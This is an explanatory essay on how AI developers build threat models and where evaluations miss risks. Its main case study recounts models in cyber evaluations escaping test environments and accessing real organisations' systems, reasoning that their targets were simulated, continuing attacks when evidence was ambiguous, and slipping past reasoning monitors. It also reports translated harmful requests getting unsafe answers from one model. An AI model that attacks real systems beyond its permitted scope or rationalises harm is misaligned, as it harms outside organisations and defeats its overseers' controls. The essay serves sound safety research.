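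For about two decades, cryptographers made the mistake of judging systems mainly by the security of their mathematics. The proofs were correct, but when Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines in 1993, he traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and exploited staff procedures.

### Anthropic's claim that its list is sufficient

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic tries to answer this objection for harm that models cause by their own actions. It divides the risk into three parts:

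total risk = risk through the eight listed pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, means that the second part is low. Anthropic defends this claim by saying that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of, and that it has an argument about each.

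Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for often treating one scenario as the clearest form of a danger, arguing that the scenario is unlikely, and concluding that the danger is probably unlikely too. This reasoning works only if the clearest form accounts for most of the danger. He also says that success against eight threats would be good evidence about other threats only if the eight were a "held out test set", meaning that the developer hadn't planned its protections around them.

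Suppose the listed pathways carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and the unlisted ones 0.1%. The developer builds protections that reduce the listed risk by 90%, to 0.05%, but do nothing about the rest. The total falls to 0.15%, and two-thirds of it now comes from unlisted pathways. As a developer reduces the risks on its list, the list covers a smaller share of the risk that remains.

A developer could get some evidence about threats it has missed by asking outsiders to write ten more pathways to harm without seeing its protections, then checking whether those protections would stop each one. If they stopped all ten, the 95% upper bound on the share of pathways they would fail to stop would be about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Even that bound assumes the ten are typical of the pathways nobody has thought of.

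In Anthropic's defence, some protections work against many pathways at once, and limits on a model's access would hinder even a plan that nobody foresaw. Anthropic also doesn't claim to cover every harm, and in its February report it described its focus as "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Claim 7 is a reasonable working assumption, but Anthropic uses it to support a rating of the total risk, which requires more than the judgement of the people who wrote the list. The models also have many opportunities to cause harm in unexpected ways, because Anthropic uses Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios.

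Mowshowitz also criticizes Anthropic's threat model, which covers intentional harm, for leaving out sloppy work and honest mistakes. He thinks it should include harm that a model causes as a side effect of pursuing something else. In his view, most of what went wrong at OpenAI before its models broke into Hugging Face was of this kind, including damage to the training process.

### When evaluations caused the harm

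On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and accessed the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, which it groups into three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

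In the most serious incident, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful code that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

OpenAI had assumed that the barrier around its test environment would hold, but the models exploited a flaw in it that nobody knew about. Anthropic had assumed that its test environments had no internet connection, and told the models so. The connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the environments. Checking every connection beforehand could have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it wouldn't find an unknown flaw in a barrier. An evaluator who relies on a single barrier assumes that the model can't get past it, which is part of what a cyber evaluation is meant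 to test.

In the previous section, expected harm was the number of opportunities multiplied by the chance of an attempt and the chance of success. Anthropic had removed its usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the exercises instructed them to attack. Attempts were therefore nearly certain and success was likely, so outsiders were safe only if the models had no opportunity to attack them. If evaluators believe the number of opportunities is zero, they have no reason to estimate the other two factors.

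A threat model of the evaluation itself would have made this dependence obvious. The actor is the model under test, the target is any real system it can reach, and the only defence is network isolation. Anthropic now accepts that test environments increasingly need to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure the models' propensity to attack real systems, because many of the runs may never have brought a model into contact with one. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered its questions about the period, models and types of evaluation behind the 141,006 runs. The office also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

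### What a second investigation changed

In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found these runs while assembling records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

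Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that their targets were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

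In July, Anthropic cautiously noted that the newest of the three models stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. When researchers reran that model, it usually continued the attack, so the earlier result may have been luck.

The new explanation affects what the developer has to fix. If the models had only been misinformed, closing the connection would be enough, but a reckless model could also do damage in a customer's network, where access to real systems is intentional. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, because nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have additional safeguards. That reasoning is less reassuring for companies that use models for authorised security testing, since their instructions do call for an attack.

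Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. It has since improved monitoring, hardened its environments and set requirements for partners who test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI now plans to keep its frontier training environments off the live internet.

Anthropic had not anticipated the incidents in its tests before release. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has now added one, and thinks that other gaps probably remain. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real network could be quite different.

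### Signs of a faulty threat model

Evaluators should suspect their threat model when they see any of the following:

| Sign | What may be wrong | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A model succeeds by a route nobody listed | A path to harm is missing | Whether existing defences would stop the new route |
| Real misuse looks unlike the scenarios | The actor, target, access or steps are wrong | Which entries in the written threat model differ from the real cases |
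| Experts dispute whether a model crossed a threshold | The threshold's wording doesn't match the harm | Which cases the experts would classify differently |
| Scores are high but no matching harm appears | There is an unlisted bottleneck, few people want to do it, or nobody is detecting the harm | How many cases the threat model predicted, and how many would come to light |
| Harm appears although scores are low | The tests measure a skill that the harm doesn't require | What the real case actually took |

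Anthropic's incidents show why low scores can be falsely reassuring. The models used only basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities, so a much weaker hacker could have done similar damage. Testing whether a model can discover new flaws would have measured this risk poorly. The same may be true of misuse by people. In its September misuse report, Anthropic (2026) writes that many commentators focus on AI that develops exploits at scale, but that it considers the risk more pronounced across the whole sequence of an attack.

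A threat model can also be wrong about which users the safeguards cover. Anthropic uses classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that the company ran 133 million contractor chats without them between May 2025 and April 2026. Any risk estimate that assumed the classifiers covered every user in that period was wrong about the contractors, even if none of them asked for anything dangerous.

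When evaluators see less harm than a threat model predicted, they have to consider how much of the harm they would detect. Suppose the model predicts 20 successful attacks in a year and investigators learn of nine. If every attack came to light, there would be only about a 0.5% chance of seeing nine or fewer, so the prediction was probably too high. But if only half come to light, evaluators should expect to hear of about ten, so learning of nine is no reason to revise the prediction.

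Disputes over thresholds are harder to interpret because the people involved may have an interest in the answer. Mowshowitz expects a developer to find a way around a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects a developer to treat a threshold as crossed if the model technically hasn't crossed it but obviously poses the risk it was meant to measure. In both cases the threshold's wording no longer matches the danger, and the developer should revise the wording, but only after judging the current model by the old version.

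Evaluators can sometimes correct a threat model by changing only part of it. In the ransomware scenario from an earlier section, criminals could hack their way to an administrator's account or buy a stolen login. If investigators found that most real groups were buying logins, evaluators could keep the actor, the target and the later steps. They would have to add the purchase to the attack path, work out again which step stops most attempts, and move their testing to that step.

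### Looking for what is missing

Someone may already have been harmed by the time one of these signs appears. Evaluators can look for omissions earlier through **open-ended probing**, in which testers explore a model without a fixed task, or through a monitored trial among a company's own staff, which Mowshowitz considers valuable for detecting misalignment. Both can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but they will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 2,000 sessions, 500 sessions have only a 22% chance of including an example.

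**Tracking general capability** doesn't require a list of harms. A large jump in a model's overall ability is a reason to redo the threat modelling, even if no specific test has given cause for concern. But a general index can miss a specialised improvement. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on one such index, the AECI, a lead he equates with about a month of progress. On CoBench, the test built from Anthropic's past technical problems, it was 12.5 percentage points ahead.

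**Incident review** can find things nobody imagined, and it uncovered all four of Anthropic's break-ins, but it depends on someone deciding to look. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed nothing until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and he takes this as a reason to doubt the company's confidence that it would detect a misaligned model. Search tools can also fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

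Reviews of incidents in the wider world have a different bias. Gaikwad explains that public incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they contain too few of the harms that happen elsewhere. If developers use these databases to correct their threat models, correcting them faster will mainly help people whose problems already get reported.

Gaikwad's remedy is to bring in evaluators from other languages and settings. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, are a precedent from medicine. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020, after the devices had been in clinical use for decades, a study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

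To see whether language models have a similar gap, Gaikwad took 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English-language collection, and had a program translate them into five other languages. Another program judged the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model:

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Tagalog | 5 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
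| Bengali | 8 |
| Swahili | 8 |

Gaikwad reports a 0.13% probability that chance would produce a difference this large between English and the other languages combined. That overstates the evidence, because the test treats the 375 translated requests as independent when they are the same 75 requests in five versions. Each language still provides some evidence on its own. If language made no difference, each unsafe answer would be as likely to come from the English version as from the translation, so the chance that all five to eight unsafe answers for a language came from the translation is between about 3% and 0.4% (0.5⁵ to 0.5⁸). No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, and the results apply to only one model.

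The experiment also supports a narrower conclusion than Gaikwad's argument needs. The harms all came from the English-language list, so the experiment found a gap in the languages tested, not a missing kind of harm. Once a person had thought of trying other languages, programs did all the translating and judging. UbuntuGuard, a benchmark that Gaikwad cites, is more relevant because it started with queries from 155 African experts. Its creators found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

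Evaluators can estimate how many threats they have missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams list threats separately. If one lists 20, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 are still missing.

This estimate assumes that the teams' omissions are unrelated. Two teams with the same training might find 21 threats between them, 14 of them found by both. The estimated total would also be about 21, so the teams would wrongly conclude that their list was complete. Evaluators with different backgrounds therefore add threats and make the estimate of what is missing more reliable.

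### What outsiders need to check the work

An outsider can't look for omissions without knowing what the evaluators set out to cover. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's innovation department as part of a series from an international network of AI institutes, sets out a minimum. Evaluators should disclose:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the context of use it applies to
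- what they measured and how
- which model or system they tested, and with what settings
- the uncertainty and limitations of the results
- any conflicts of interest

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, similarly concerns what developers disclose about evaluations in their model reports.

ISED's advice on context is the most relevant to threat models. A result for someone who asks a question once may not apply to an attacker who rephrases it hundreds of times, and readers can't tell which situation the evaluators had in mind unless the evaluators say so.

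ISED advises keeping private any dangerous test questions, methods for getting around safeguards, and enough of the test set that developers can't train on all of it. Evaluators can share more with governments and other trusted bodies, and developers may need the full findings to fix their models. Evaluators can still tell the public how they built and checked a dataset without releasing it.

Gaikwad would add a statement of what an evaluation leaves out, including languages, jurisdictions and settings. This takes almost no effort and is probably the most useful disclosure for finding gaps. If evaluators write "we did not consider employees", a critic can start there instead of having to guess from "we tested attacks by outsiders" whether employees were considered.

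The summer's incidents showed that evaluators need to keep records of their tests. A column in SC Media recommends a dated record of each run, with the version of the environment, the network access it actually had, the list of targets and the safeguards in place. Customers could then find out whether a fault discovered later had affected their own tests.

Such records might also resolve a discrepancy between two accounts of the incidents. According to the column, Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed, including a similar one at OpenAI, to the same issue in one evaluation scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. Both could be true if the scenarios shared a set-up, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

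Access to the underlying evidence makes a stronger review possible. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August Risk Report but didn't use it. METR has an initial eight weeks to review the incidents. It has wide access to records, including ones from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. Anthropic has also published the record of the Mythos 5 run, so other researchers can test Anthropic's interpretation of it.

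Outsiders can also check whether a company has promised to look for unknown risks. In December 2025, SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median score for risk identification, which includes modelling how a risk leads to harm, was 16%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 47% in this area.

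Most companies scored near zero when SaferAI rated their commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and described no process for detecting others. Some companies have since revised their frameworks. SaferAI scored what companies had written down, so a company with a score of zero might still have a good team searching for unlisted threats. But outsiders would have no commitment to hold it to if the search stopped.
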